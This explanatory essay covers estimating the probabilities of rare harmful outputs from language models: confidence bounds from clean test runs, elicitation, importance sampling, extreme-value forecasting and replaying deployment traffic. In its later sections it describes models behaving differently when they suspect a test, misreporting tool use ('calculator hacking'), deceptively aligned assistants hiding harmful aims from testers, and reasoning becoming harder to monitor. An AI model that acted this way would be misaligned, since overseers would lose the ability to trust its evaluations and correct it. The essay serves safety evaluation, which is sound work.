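# When tail-probability estimates can certify that a language-model behaviour is effectively absent

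## What a tail-probability estimate measures and what "absent" can mean

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random from a probability distribution. The same question can therefore get different answers, some common and some very rare. A tail-probability estimate approximates how likely a model is to produce a particular kind of output that is too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. Researchers want these estimates mostly for outputs that would do serious harm, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon.

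Suppose a developer collects 10,000 answers from a model, checks each one for such instructions and finds none. By themselves, the clean answers support only a claim about how often the model produces such instructions, which is weaker than the claim that it will not or cannot produce them. How much weaker depends on what the developer drew at random, how the software picked tokens, and what "absent" means.

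### The quantity and its two sources of chance

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the problem formally. An input distribution D is a specified random source of prompts. The model M turns a prompt x into an output M(x), and a classifier C returns 1 if that output shows the target behaviour and 0 if it does not. The quantity to estimate is

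Pr over x ~ D of [ C(M(x)) = 1 ],

the probability that a prompt drawn from D leads the model to an output that C marks. C can be any fixed yes-or-no procedure. Wu and Hilton suggest, for example, that one could formalise "the model writes buggy code" as "GPT-4, asked whether this code contains bugs, ends its reply with YES".

Every term in the formula affects the probability. Switching from ordinary customer traffic to a list of hostile prompts changes it even if the model stays the same, and so does using a stricter classifier. Kaur (2026), who works at a security vendor's research lab, makes this point about published safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur argues that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone, because it also depends on the testing procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol.

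In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the model always output its top-scoring token, so each prompt had one fixed answer and only the choice of prompt was random. Models in public use generally sample their answers, so the answer to a given prompt is random too. The per-prompt probability p(x) is the chance that a sampled answer to a fixed prompt x shows the target behaviour. The overall probability is the average of p(x) over prompts drawn from D. Jones, Tong and colleagues call p(x) the "elicitation probability" in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), and Angell, Singhal and colleagues call it "query-risk" in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

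Two models can have the same overall probability of showing a behaviour, say about 1 in 10,000, and still differ greatly in practice. Model A might show it in one answer out of 10,000 whatever the prompt, while model B shows it every time on one prompt in 10,000 and practically never on the others. Anyone who keeps asking model A the same question will eventually see the behaviour. Repeating a question to model B is nearly useless, but someone who learns the right prompt can produce the behaviour at will. Such rare prompts are one reason for this research. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, points out that prompts which almost never occur in training can become common in use, for instance because an adversary picks them.

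Angell and colleagues studied the other source of chance, the random sampling of answers. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round safety training, and drew 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, taking the top-scoring token at every step, an automated judge found a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 sampled answers, 74.0% of the requests had at least one. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These shares depend heavily on the judge's accuracy, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer to most requests even if there were none. Still, one answer per prompt is clearly a poor guide to the range of answers a model can give.

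The strength of the evidence from the developer's 10,000 clean answers depends on how they were sampled. One answer to each of 10,000 prompts from D is evidence about the average over D, while 10,000 answers to one prompt are evidence about that prompt only. A hundred answers to each of a hundred prompts also total 10,000, but if only a few unusual prompts trigger the behaviour, this test is hardly stronger than asking each of the hundred prompts once.

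### Why absence cannot mean probability zero

It would be convenient to call a behaviour absent when its probability is zero. Under standard sampling that never happens. At each step the network assigns every token v in its vocabulary a score s(v), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q(v) = exp(s(v)/τ) / Σ exp(s(u)/τ), where the sum runs over all tokens u.

Lowering the temperature τ concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every text within the length limit has a positive probability after every prompt, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) remark in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for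 Large Language Models* that a model's probability of harmful output is "rarely exactly zero". With untruncated softmax sampling, it is never zero if the classifier would mark at least one text of permitted length.

We learn almost nothing about a particular model from this fact. An untrained network with random weights also gives a correct weapon recipe a positive probability. If each of the 50 tokens in a text has a probability of one in a thousand, the text has a probability of 10^-150, so nobody will ever see it sampled.

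A token does get a probability of exactly zero if the software discards it before sampling. Greedy decoding keeps only the top-scoring token. Top-k sampling keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives all these rules from one optimisation problem and uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0. Plain softmax at temperature 1 gives the tokens probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Greedy decoding sets the last one to exactly zero, and so does top-k sampling with k = 2. Softmax at temperature 0.1 leaves it positive, at roughly one in ten trillion. The scores are the same in every case, and so is whatever the network has learnt.

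In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a document from its training data and checked whether it would continue with the next 50. Greedy decoding matched the document for 36 tokens, then chose the model's first-ranked token where the document has the second-ranked one, and never returned to the original text. The probability of reproducing the passage is therefore exactly zero under greedy decoding, but 16.2% under top-k sampling with k = 40. A tester who relied on greedy decoding would have missed a passage that the model had memorised.

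Finding the probability of one fixed text doesn't require sampling. As *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains, a single pass of the network over the text gives the probability of every token in it, and hence of the whole text. Most behaviours of interest, however, cover an enormous set of texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different 100-token answers, and no computer can add up the probabilities of all those that a classifier would mark as showing the behaviour, so the total probability has to be estimated.

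### What a clean run bounds

A clean test can put a ceiling on the probability. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the ceiling for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, and the same argument works for prompts. Let p be the probability of the behaviour in one trial, and let the n trials be independent. One trial comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Now choose a small number δ, the risk of error that the tester will accept, and find the value of p at which a clean run would have exactly that probability:

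(1 − p)^n = δ, which gives p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

At any larger p, a clean run would be less likely than δ. After a clean run the tester can therefore state, with confidence 1 − δ, that

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the ceiling is close to −ln(δ)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, the ceiling at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

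For 10,000 clean answers the ceiling is 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a billion queries from the same distribution could produce the behaviour 300,000 times without contradicting the test. To lower the ceiling to one expected occurrence per billion queries, the developer would need about three billion clean answers. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one occurrence in n queries as 1 minus the product of each query's chance of staying clean. Even if the probability is one in a billion on every query, the chance of at least one occurrence in a billion queries is 63%.

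The ceiling is an upper bound on p, not an estimate of it. The true value may be 2 in 10,000 or far smaller, and as Wu and Hilton note, a count of zero cannot distinguish 10^-10 from 10^-20. The 95% confidence means that if p were as high as 3 in 10,000, only one such test in twenty would produce a count of zero. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of lying below the ceiling. Some papers calculate the ceiling slightly differently. Nazeri and colleagues, for instance, use a two-sided interval, which replaces δ with δ/2 and raises the 95% ceiling from about 3/n to about 3.7/n.

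The assumptions behind the formula matter more than such conventions. A classifier that catches only half of the real occurrences doubles the ceiling on the true rate. The developer who drew a hundred prompts and took a hundred answers to each does not have ten thousand independent observations. If each prompt either always or never produces the behaviour, the ceiling on the average over D is about 3%, a hundred times higher than the 0.03% that ten thousand independent answers would give.

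How much evidence a clean run provides also depends on which failure rates are being compared. Kaur calculates this for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that gives harmful output at a rate of 1 in 1,000 is 77% as likely to produce a clean run as a model with half that rate, so a clean run hardly helps to tell them apart. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run favours the better model by almost 14 to 1. Tests of ordinary size therefore work for fairly common failures but are much less informative about rare ones.

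### Rare, resistant to elicitation, or missing

None of this arithmetic concerns what the model would do under other conditions. A developer who calls a behaviour absent might mean any of the following:

- The behaviour is rare in a stated use. Its probability under a given input distribution, with given sampling settings, lies below a given bound.
- The behaviour resists elicitation. People who deliberately try to bring it out, by prompting or by altering the model, fail within a stated budget of effort.
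- The model does not hold the ability at all, so that there is nothing for any prompt or alteration to release.

Clean sampling can establish that a behaviour is rare, but not that it resists elicitation or that the model lacks the ability. A model that has learnt to refuse questions about explosives may refuse 10,000 times in a row and still have the answers stored in its weights. The claim that a model lacks an ability covers every possible prompt and alteration, which no finite series of attempts can exhaust. In practice, resistance to elicitation is therefore the strongest claim that testing can support directly.

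We can call a behaviour suppressed if the model rarely or never shows it under the tested conditions but some change that does not itself supply the ability brings it back. We can call it absent if no such change brings it back within a stated budget. Absence is therefore relative to the budget, and an attempt with a larger budget may bring the behaviour back. A certificate is a claim that specifies the behaviour and its classifier, the inputs, the permitted changes, the probability bound and the confidence. The developer tried no changes to the model or its sampling settings, so its certificate would permit none. Its claim would be that, for prompts from D, the classifier marks at most 3 answers in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

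Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction for capabilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, which studies models trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability. In their example of translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is hidden from a developer or auditor if a suitable prompt exists but they do not know it.

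Greenblatt and colleagues offer this definition informally, and note that it makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has found might bring it out. Their definition also excludes capabilities that appear only after further training. That is suitable for a model the public can reach only through a company's interface, but too narrow for one whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The definition of "suppressed" above includes these capabilities.

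The words "exhibit" and "possess" apply to capabilities, but many target behaviours are tendencies. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Any fluent model can flatter the user, so whether it does is a matter of propensity. Writing a working exploit for a software flaw requires a capability, and whether a model writes one on request also depends on its propensities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. A low propensity is one reason a model may have a capability without displaying it.

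These two kinds of claim need different evidence. A propensity is how often a behaviour occurs under stated conditions, so counting occurrences is the right way to study it, and one stray occurrence changes little. The conditions must be explicit because instructions can change a propensity substantially. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, for example, uses system prompts to shift models along a scale from −3 to +3. Counting may still not be enough. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticizes most existing indicators of propensity for merely aggregating a tendency, and proposes a formal model to replace them.

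A model has a capability if some fair way of asking produces success. One reproducible success is therefore strong evidence of the capability, while failures are much weaker evidence against it, since a refusal or a clumsy prompt can explain them. Kaur argues that if a test yields a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, whereas a run with no successes multiplies them by about 1, however many trials it includes. The claim about the number of trials is too strong. If a capable model would show the behaviour once in 1,000 trials, 10,000 trials without it are good evidence that the model lacks the capability. But if a capable model would almost never show the behaviour, detecting it may take far more trials than anyone will run.

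Some isolated successes are due to chance. A program that guesses four-digit codes at random is right, on average, once in 10,000 attempts. To tell a weak ability from luck, a tester needs a reference model that is known to lack the ability, because its success rate shows how often success occurs by chance.

### Tools for reaching rare behaviour

Importance sampling measures a rare event without waiting for it to happen. The tester draws samples from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the behaviour is common, and then weights each occurrence by how likely the original was to produce it compared with the proposal. If p(y) is the probability of a text y under the original and q(y) its probability under the proposal, then

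Pr under p of [ C(y) = 1 ] = average over y ~ q of [ p(y)/q(y) × C(y) ].

If 50 of 100 samples from the proposal show the behaviour, and each of those 50 texts is 500,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 50 × (1/500,000) ÷ 100, or one in a million. Direct sampling, which runs the unmodified model and counts, would need about a million draws to see the behaviour once. Wu and Hilton apply the method to prompts, drawing them from an altered distribution. Angell and colleagues keep the prompt and alter the model, estimating probabilities of around 10^-4 with 500 samples. The formula is exact only if the proposal can produce every text showing the behaviour that the original can produce. Even then, a finite sample from a poor proposal may miss the texts that contribute most to the probability.

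KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. KL(p‖q) is the average of ln(p(y)/q(y)) over outcomes y drawn from p, measured in nats. It is zero when p and q are identical, and infinite when p can produce something that q cannot. Angell and colleagues therefore require a finite KL divergence from the original model to the proposal. The order of the two distributions matters. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51 nats with the fair coin as p and 0.37 nats with the biased coin as p.

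Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Activations are the lists of numbers that the network passes from layer to layer. A tester averages them over examples that show the behaviour and subtracts the average over examples that do not. Adding that difference to the activations during a run usually makes the behaviour more common, and the tester can scale the effect up or down. Angell and colleagues build their proposals this way.

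Unlike prompting and steering, fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training, either on a small set of chosen examples or with a reward for chosen results. It can also be used to elicit abilities, but its results are harder to interpret, because the same training can either bring out a suppressed ability or teach a missing one.

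## The view that rarity in real use is enough

A developer deciding whether to release a model can argue that it needs to know only whether a harmful behaviour will occur in the planned deployment, because text that the model never writes harms nobody. Suppose a model has memorised a working weapon recipe, but each query has only a 10^-15 chance of drawing it out. Over a trillion queries, the chance that the recipe appears even once is 0.1%. On this view, proof that the weights contain the recipe should not change the release decision, because it would not change that probability.

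If developers also had to show that a model lacked dangerous knowledge, they could hardly release a capable one, since a model that can teach chemistry well has much of the knowledge a poisoner would want. A rate of occurrence is easier to act on. The developer can compare it between two candidate models, multiply it by the expected number of queries, weigh the result against the benefits of release, and check afterwards whether the prediction came true. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, start from the premise that the goal of testing before release is to assess the risks of deployment and so inform the decision to release.

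The argument applies to a model that people can use only through the developer's service. If the weights are public, the developer also has to plan for people retraining the model, which a rate measured on ordinary prompts does not cover. Even for a closed service, direct sampling cannot measure the rate of a very rare behaviour. Jones and colleagues try to solve this problem by extrapolating from a small test, and OpenAI tries to solve it by replaying real conversations.

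### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

A count of harmful answers does not distinguish a refused prompt that had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer from one that had a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues therefore measure the probability p(x) that each test prompt x produces the target behaviour, and study how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. In most of their experiments, the target behaviour is one fixed sentence containing dangerous information, so they can compute p(x) without sampling.

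They forecast Q(n), the threshold that the behaviour's per-prompt probability exceeds on only one prompt in n. Among n deployment prompts, about one should have a probability above Q(n), so Q(n) estimates the behaviour's probability on the most dangerous prompt the deployment will meet. When n is far larger than the number of test prompts, nobody has measured Q(n), so the method has to extrapolate.

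It does so on a transformed scale. Each prompt gets a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. A probability close to 0 has a very low score and a probability close to 1 a very high one. The score has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line drawn through scores can run on indefinitely without ever implying a probability above 1.

Now let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The central assumption is that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line:

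log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

This comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For a wide range of underlying distributions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. One is the Gumbel distribution, under which a value exceeds x with probability 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β) and μ and β are constants. For large x, this probability is almost equal to ε, so its logarithm is close to −x/β + μ/β, a straight line in x. The largest of N scores exceeds a high value about N times as often as a single score does, so going from maxima back to single scores shifts the intercept b by log N and does not change the slope.

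Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel family over the other two by analogy with training, where a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) falls along a predictable curve as developers use more computation. Picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so its result might improve with n in a similar way. The analogy makes the choice plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from how accurate the forecasts are.

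The fit uses only the ten highest scores in the test. With m test prompts, the k-th highest score gets the estimate S = k/m, and ordinary least squares supplies a and b. To forecast for n prompts, set S equal to 1/n and solve for the score:

−log n = aψ + b, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The forecast is then Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)). In the paper's version of the solved formula, b has the opposite sign, which doesn't follow from the preceding line and is presumably a misprint.

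For example, a test of 1,000 prompts might have a highest per-prompt probability of one in 10,000 and a tenth highest of one in a million, with the eight between them on the line through these two. The scores at the two ends are −2.22 and −2.63, and the corresponding values of log S are log(1/1,000) = −6.91 and log(10/1,000) = −4.61. The slope a is therefore about −5.68 and b about −19.5.

| Number of prompts n | Score | Probability for the most dangerous prompt |
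|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

With the misprinted sign, the last forecast would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

A test that took one answer from each of these 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no instance of the behaviour, and that result would have been consistent with up to 300 occurrences in 100,000 queries. The forecast is much more specific, because the fitted line implies about a one-in-eight chance that at least one of 100,000 answers shows the behaviour, if the 990 lower-scoring prompts contribute almost nothing.

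The line also rises without limit. In the example, the forecast for the most dangerous prompt passes 50% at about 2.4 billion prompts, and any line with a negative a eventually does the same. Such a forecast can therefore support the claim that a behaviour will probably not occur within a stated number of queries, but never the claim that the model lacks the behaviour. People who think rarity in use is enough don't need the second claim.

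### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues needed deployments large enough to contain rare events but small enough to measure in full. They wrote 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model without safety training generate 100,000 prompts for each, all designed to draw out the answer. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest per-prompt probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

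Jones and colleagues' baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores (equivalently, a log-normal distribution to −log p), so the many harmless prompts largely determine its shape. They measure error as the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and true values, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 for the extreme-value method and 2.4 for the baseline, or factors of roughly 50 and 250. For the share of prompts that exceed a fixed probability, such as 50%, the gap was much wider, with errors of about 0.8 for the extreme-value method and more than 3 for the baseline.

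Most forecasts did better than the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Overall, 72% came within a factor of ten, and the share was 86% when Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average is high because some forecasts missed very badly. If the 72% and the average describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

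Fitting a line to ten points makes such misses likely. If the highest probability in the example above were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, and the other nine were unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would jump from 1.7% to about 14%. A developer's forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include one unusually effective prompt.

The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so this one tends to overestimate, which is the safer error. In an experiment on automated attacks, Jones and colleagues also found that the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast.

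Fixed sentences are an artificial target, since a model can give away the same information in many wordings. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt and looked for a telling keyword anywhere in them. The average error was only 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. When no test prompt succeeded more than half the time but some deployment prompt did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. But 500 samples are too few to detect a per-prompt probability of one in a million, so the experiments tested very small probabilities only for fixed sentences, not for realistic behaviours. Jones and colleagues propose closing this gap with importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues' estimator was later built to do.

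The method also did well on behaviour that no attacker was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and paired them with two-option questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does when it acts freely.

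Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to carry over to billions of queries, but no test extended beyond about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six, and nobody has checked whether the line on their plot stays straight that far.

### Replaying real traffic

The prompts in these experiments came from a model, so they are weak evidence of what real users will ask. OpenAI's deployment simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), uses prompts from real users. It picks a random user message from recent conversations with the current model, after identifying information has been removed, and keeps everything up to and including that message. The candidate model writes the next reply, and automated graders check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying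 about tool use. The share of replies flagged for each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for that kind. After release, the same graders run on real traffic to check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In one comparison, Williams and colleagues tested the simulation against a curated set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, which OpenAI already used for its safety reports. They compared how well the two methods predicted whether the rates of nine kinds of forbidden content would rise or fall with the next release. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the curated prompts 7 times (54%).

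Three of the six misses by the curated prompts concerned extremist content. None of the four models failed a curated prompt on this topic, yet the failure rate in real traffic went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000 replies. These rates are noisy because they rest on few occurrences, but they illustrate how a model can score perfectly on hard prompts and still fail in ordinary use.

A cruder forecast, which assumes that the next model will misbehave as often as the last, did much better. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score across all 20 was no better. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and for those the old rate was hard to improve on. Eleven rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the simulation came closer for eight of them. For lying about tools, the old rate was 65 per 100,000, the simulation predicted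 198, and the real figure was 207. A developer who mostly wants warning of large changes would prefer the simulation, though the developer can't be sure in advance which rates will change.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, was closer to the real rate than the forecast was.

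To rule out the prompts as the cause of the large errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment. Most of the large errors remained. They came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and with a perfect copy of the real environment the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can improve a simulated environment but cannot control what users will ask. It also means that software unrelated to the model or the prompts can make a forecast wrong.

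Simulations cannot reliably detect the rarest harms. OpenAI puts the limit at one in 200,000 messages, and a harm at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. Finding a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for requires more examples. Williams and colleagues required ten in about 700,000 conversations before counting on their audit to notice a new type. They calculated that the true rate must be about 0.003%, or one in 35,000, to be nearly sure of getting ten. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear at all in a simulation of one million.

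Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations to reach rarer events, then correcting for the resulting bias. Neither they nor Jones and colleagues claim that developers should look only at how often a behaviour occurs in use. OpenAI describes the simulation as a complement to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model, and to targeted analysis of rare risks.

### The case against searching for the behaviour

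Because rare behaviours are hard to catch with random prompts, a tester can instead search for a prompt that produces the behaviour, or fine-tune the model until it appears. Jones and colleagues object that such a search can mislead in both directions.

Adversarial search can find failures that will never matter. An optimiser that adjusts a prompt token by token may end with a string of 20 tokens that no one would write. The chance of drawing that string at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is about 10^-94. A developer who delays release because of it is reacting to an event that ordinary use won't produce.

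A search can also miss prompts that matter. It may get stuck on a mediocre prompt when a far better one exists, or it may vary the wrong part of the input. If the behaviour depends on the system prompt, for example, a search over user messages can fail however long it runs. A failed search therefore doesn't give a probability, whereas a random sample gives at least an upper bound.

I think the second half of this argument is stronger, and it holds for any use of elicitation to show that something is absent. The first half depends on who the users are. An attacker who runs the same optimiser could find a string that nobody would type by accident, and might then publish it. Jones and colleagues do not reject elicitation. They write that forecasts and searches rest on different assumptions about what carries over to real use, and that weighing those assumptions against each other can lead to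 better decisions.

### When real prompts differ from test prompts

Every forecast so far assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same input distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and study only changes in the number of prompts. This assumption is the main weakness of the view that rarity in use is enough, because that view concerns future use, and future prompts may come from a different distribution.

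A weaker assumption is enough, namely that no prompt is more than R times as common in deployment as in the test. The overall probability is an average of p(x) over prompts, so it can be at most R times as high in deployment as in the test. If R is 10, a ceiling of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3 in 1,000, which is still useful. But if users send even one kind of prompt that the test could never have drawn, no finite R exists and the test sets no ceiling for deployment.

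The evidence on ordinary drift is fairly reassuring. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with much older models from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these prompts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Rates typically varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one deployment to the next, although the largest changes came with new models.

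But these are averages over fairly common misbehaviour, which many different prompts produce. The rarer a behaviour is, the more its rate may depend on a handful of prompts. A behaviour might occur on only one prompt, which makes up one query in 10,000. If someone posts that prompt online and it grows to 1% of queries, the behaviour becomes a hundred times as common, even though the model hasn't changed.

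Some users will deliberately try to elicit the behaviour. The prompts in Jones and colleagues' misuse experiments were independent draws, written without reference to the target model's answers. A real attacker reads the refusal, rewords the request and tries again, and a small rewording can change p(x). Ten thousand such attempts may be much more likely to elicit the behaviour than ten thousand random prompts, so a line fitted to random prompts would underestimate the risk. Honest users will also bring a more capable model tasks that they never gave the old one, and archives of old conversations won't contain those tasks.

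OpenAI's sample leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, users who opt out of having their data used to improve models, and all API traffic. An attacker could stay out of the sample in several of these ways.

Defenders of the view can reply that forecasting can continue after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest per-prompt probability in live traffic to gauge how close the model is to producing the behaviour, and refitting the line as new prompts come in. Live traffic includes prompts from current attackers, so the mismatch shrinks. This is a good reply for harms that build up over many occurrences. It is much weaker for harms where a single success is a disaster, because the attack that changes the distribution may also be the one that succeeds.

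### Models that suspect a test

Test prompts can also differ from real ones in ways that only the model detects. If a model behaves better on prompts it identifies as likely tests, its rate of bad behaviour will be lower in testing than in use, however many prompts the tester draws. OpenAI's alignment researchers have written that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of tests for misaligned behaviour.

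Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. In the worst case, though, the model always behaves well when the thought occurs to it, and the thought never occurs in real use. Only the 4% of runs without the thought would then be informative about real use. Ten thousand clean answers would count as 400, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the behaviour's rate would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 75 in 10,000.

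The true effect is probably smaller, but nobody has published its size. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's safety report on the model, in which reviewers with access to the model's internals judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the report gives little or no indication of which way those choices went or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the measured rates.

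Replayed traffic offers a way around the problem because its conversations resemble actual use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from actual use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated ones. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. In its written reasoning, the model discussed how it was being overseen or graded in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of conversations from alignment tests. The rates for simulated conversations were all within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

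For chat, this is the best defence of the view against the problem of suspicion, and I find it convincing for models like GPT-5.2. A more perceptive model has more grounds for suspicion. For example, it might notice that it didn't write the earlier replies in a replayed conversation, which come from its predecessor.

A convincing simulation is harder to build for models that work as agents, using tools over many steps. Testers cannot run an unreleased model on live systems, so they have a second model simulate each tool's response. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare real and simulated endings of the same coding session and pick the real one. With a basic tool simulator, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator gained access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time,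 a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

Even a perfect replay needs a grader that can recognise the misbehaviour. For several of OpenAI's categories, such as stating as fact something the model has identified as false in its reasoning, the grader relies on what the model writes while it thinks. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. If models write down less of their reasoning, the measured rate of these behaviours could fall while the real rate stays the same.

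## The view that a broad input distribution and model internals can show absence

If a model behaves well whenever an input looks like a test, more tests of the same kind won't expose it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to detect such a model by estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a deliberately broad range of inputs, analysing the network itself instead of waiting for an example. If the estimate were no higher than for a harmless model, that would be evidence that the behaviour is absent across the whole range, which is a much stronger claim than that it is rare in ordinary use.

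### Why a deliberate model should stand out

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for this view with the example of an imaginary AI engineering assistant that reads project descriptions and suggests actions. The assistant must never suggest something that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. Suppose it is "deceptively aligned", meaning it has harmful aims and hides them during training. Testers present it with thousands of invented opportunities to do harm, and it passes because it recognises each one as a test.

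But the assistant will probably make a mistake eventually. ARC suggests treating the testers' process for producing inputs as the input distribution D. The testers may never find an input that causes such a mistake, but their process has some chance of producing one. If that chance is one in a trillion, the assistant's probability of catastrophic behaviour over D is also about one in a trillion.

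A harmless assistant could only produce the same behaviour by accident, which would practically never happen because a working plan for a doomsday device is long and specific. Suppose the accidental rate is 10^-150, the probability of the unlikely 50-token text in the earlier example. One in a trillion is 10^138 times higher, so even an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a million would distinguish the two assistants.

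This argument needs a wide input distribution, D, and a strict definition of the behaviour. Wu and Hilton want D to be "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to any input the model could receive in use. They also want a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could not meet it by accident. Rudeness would not qualify, because harmless models are sometimes rude. The method therefore suits elaborate, purposeful acts and gives little information about ordinary lapses.

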